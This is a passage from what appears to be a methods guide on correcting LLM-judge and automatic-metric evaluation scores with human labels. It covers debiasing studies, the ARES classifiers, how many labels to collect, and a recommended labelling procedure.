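Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and of answers to web questions, and combined them with older metrics of word overlap and sentence similarity. The best combinations reduced the cost of labelling by only 7–13%. On one system's answers, the overlap metric ROUGE-L had a correlation of just 0.31 with human judgements.

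Disagreement between raters also limited the savings. Let *γ* be the variance due to raters divided by the variance due to real differences between answers, and let *ρ* now be the correlation with the average verdict of many raters. The labels are then worth

(1 + *γ*) / (1 − *ρ*² + *γ*)

times as many labels without the metric. For the web answers *γ* was 0.95, so even a perfect metric would only about double the value of each label. Better instructions can reduce the noise. When raters corrected a summary instead of scoring it from 1 to 3, *γ* fell from 1.00 to 0.36.

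### Why each system needs its own labels

Using one set of evaluator error rates to correct every system's score fails under differential error, when those rates differ between systems. The terse and wordy systems from the section on comparisons are equally accurate. If we correct both scores with the error rates for the terse system (a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85), we get 80% for the terse system and 65% for the wordy one, so the false gap grows from 12 points to 15.

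Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a Youden's index of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
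|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted difference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made a wrong conclusion look even more certain. Only the weighted difference ranked the better model first, and even its interval excluded the true lead, perhaps because the labelled questions were unrepresentative. On mathematics questions, the models were almost tied and their error rates didn't differ significantly, yet sharing the rates turned a lead of 0.3 points into a significant deficit of 8.9. A test that finds no difference in error rates is therefore weak evidence that sharing them is safe.

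Sharing labels between systems is more defensible when the evaluator's error rates are the same for both and only the share of right answers differs. The Rogan–Gladen correction then works, but the difference estimator doesn't. Suppose we reuse the labels from our 70% system for one that is 30% correct. The evaluator passes 41% of the new answers, which the Rogan–Gladen formula converts to 30%. The difference estimator adds the old difference of 0.01 and gives 42%. In a test on Chatbot Arena votes in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed nearly unbiased when the share of positive labels changed, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points.

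Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on a labelled sample also hold for other kinds of data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs of reviews of scientific papers to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether the reviews in a pair made similar points. The labelled pairs all involved AI reviews, but the paper also applies the correction to pairs of reviews written by two people. It calls the assumption that the error rates are the same for these pairs plausible but untested.

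### ARES: small classifiers with a few hundred labels

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) combined the difference estimator with small, fixed judges to grade systems that answer questions using retrieved passages. For each kind of passage collection, a language model wrote questions with good and bad answers, and the researchers trained three DeBERTa classifiers on them. The classifiers judged whether the passage was relevant, whether it supported the answer and whether the answer was relevant to the question.

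The main test had nine artificial systems, whose true success rates rose from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. With 300 human labels in total, the average Kendall correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.92. Labelling 150 answers from each system, 1,350 in all, gave a correlation of 0.83. This comparison is the basis for the paper's claim of 78% fewer labels.

Most of the result seems to come from the classifiers, which scored 0.88 without any correction. With the plain difference estimator, labels shared by all nine systems add the same amount to every score, so they can't change the ranking. The correction did improve the ranking, and the paper doesn't explain why. The test also avoided differential error, because the artificial systems mixed good and bad examples from the same sources in different proportions.

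Two tests used human labels of whether the passage supported each real answer. In one, the classifier was right about only 62.5% of the answers, but the corrected average was 47.8%, close to the true 45.8%. The 200 labels alone could have come about as close, since their average would have had a standard error of 3.5 points. The classifiers also failed when the task changed a lot. When classifiers trained on English questions graded systems in other languages, the ranking correlation fell to 0.33.

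Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried between 25 and 400 labels and recommend at least 150. They used the same labelled set to decide when to stop training the classifiers and to correct the classifiers' scores. Reusing the set breaks the assumption that the grader is independent of the labels, and may have made the classifiers' errors look smaller than they were on other answers.

### How many labels to collect

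The number of labels depends on the margin of error the researcher wants. This table continues the running example, with 10,000 graded answers.

| 95% margin of error | Labels alone | Plain difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 320 | 210 | 170 |
| ±3 points | 900 | 610 | 490 |
| ±2 points | 2,000 | 1,570 | 1,150 |

These numbers are for one system. Estimating the gap between two such systems to within five points would take about 350 labels for each, even with the weighted estimator. Labelling both systems' answers to the same questions can reduce the number needed, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. A pilot sample of 50 to 100 answers gives a rough value for the correlation, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning the rest of the labelling.

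A sensible procedure would be:

1. **Fix the evaluator.** Choose the template, direction and threshold before collecting these labels, using other labelled answers if necessary.
2. **Sample at random within each system.** If the evaluator grades separate statements, sample whole answers, since statements from the same answer tend to share errors.
3. **Label blind.** Hide the system's name and the evaluator's grade. Raters who see the grade may drift towards it, which would make the evaluator look too accurate.
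4. **Use several raters.** Divide the answers among them so that the result doesn't depend on one person's leniency, and have at least two people label some of the same answers to measure disagreement.
5. **Correct each system separately.** The weighted difference is a good default. For a comparison, calculate the interval for the gap itself and keep answers to the same question together.
6. **Report the raw score, the corrected score and the interval.** Fiedler also recommends reporting the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity on each system and whether the systems shared labels.
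7. **Repeat when the systems or questions change.** If only the evaluator changes, the researcher can run the new one on the answers that people have already labelled.

Having several people label every answer is an inefficient way to estimate an average. If raters vary as much as answers do, which was nearly true for the web answers in Chaganty and colleagues' study, an average from 200 answers with three raters each has twice the variance of an average from 600 answers with one rater each. However, estimating the share of answers that most raters accept requires at least three raters per answer.

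### Errors the correction leaves in place

The correction treats the human labels as correct. If the raters wrongly reject 10% of right answers, the correction moves the estimate in our example towards 63% instead of 70%. More labels from the same raters would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not remove this error.

Bad references cause the same problem if raters judge only whether an answer matches the reference. Chaganty and colleagues describe a question about when in pregnancy a woman can feel the fetus move. The reference answer, "37 to 41 weeks", was wrong, but two systems that gave it got a perfect ROUGE-L score. Raters who compared the answer with the reference would have accepted it too, but the raters in this study checked answers against source passages and rejected it. They accepted only 73.5% of the dataset's reference answers. Labels collected this way can correct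 the average for bad references, but they take more work to collect.

An unrepresentative sample can make the estimate worse than the raw score. In the previous section's example of 200 answers, the average score was 0.685 and people accepted 73%. If the researcher had people label only the 40 uncertain answers, those scoring between 0.25 and 0.75, the labelled answers would have an average score of 0.525 and an acceptance rate of 65%, a difference of 0.125. Adding this difference to the overall average gives 81%, which is further from 73% than the original 68.5%. To use these labels, the researcher would also need labels for a random sample of the other 160 answers. If people label one in ten of those, each should count ten times.
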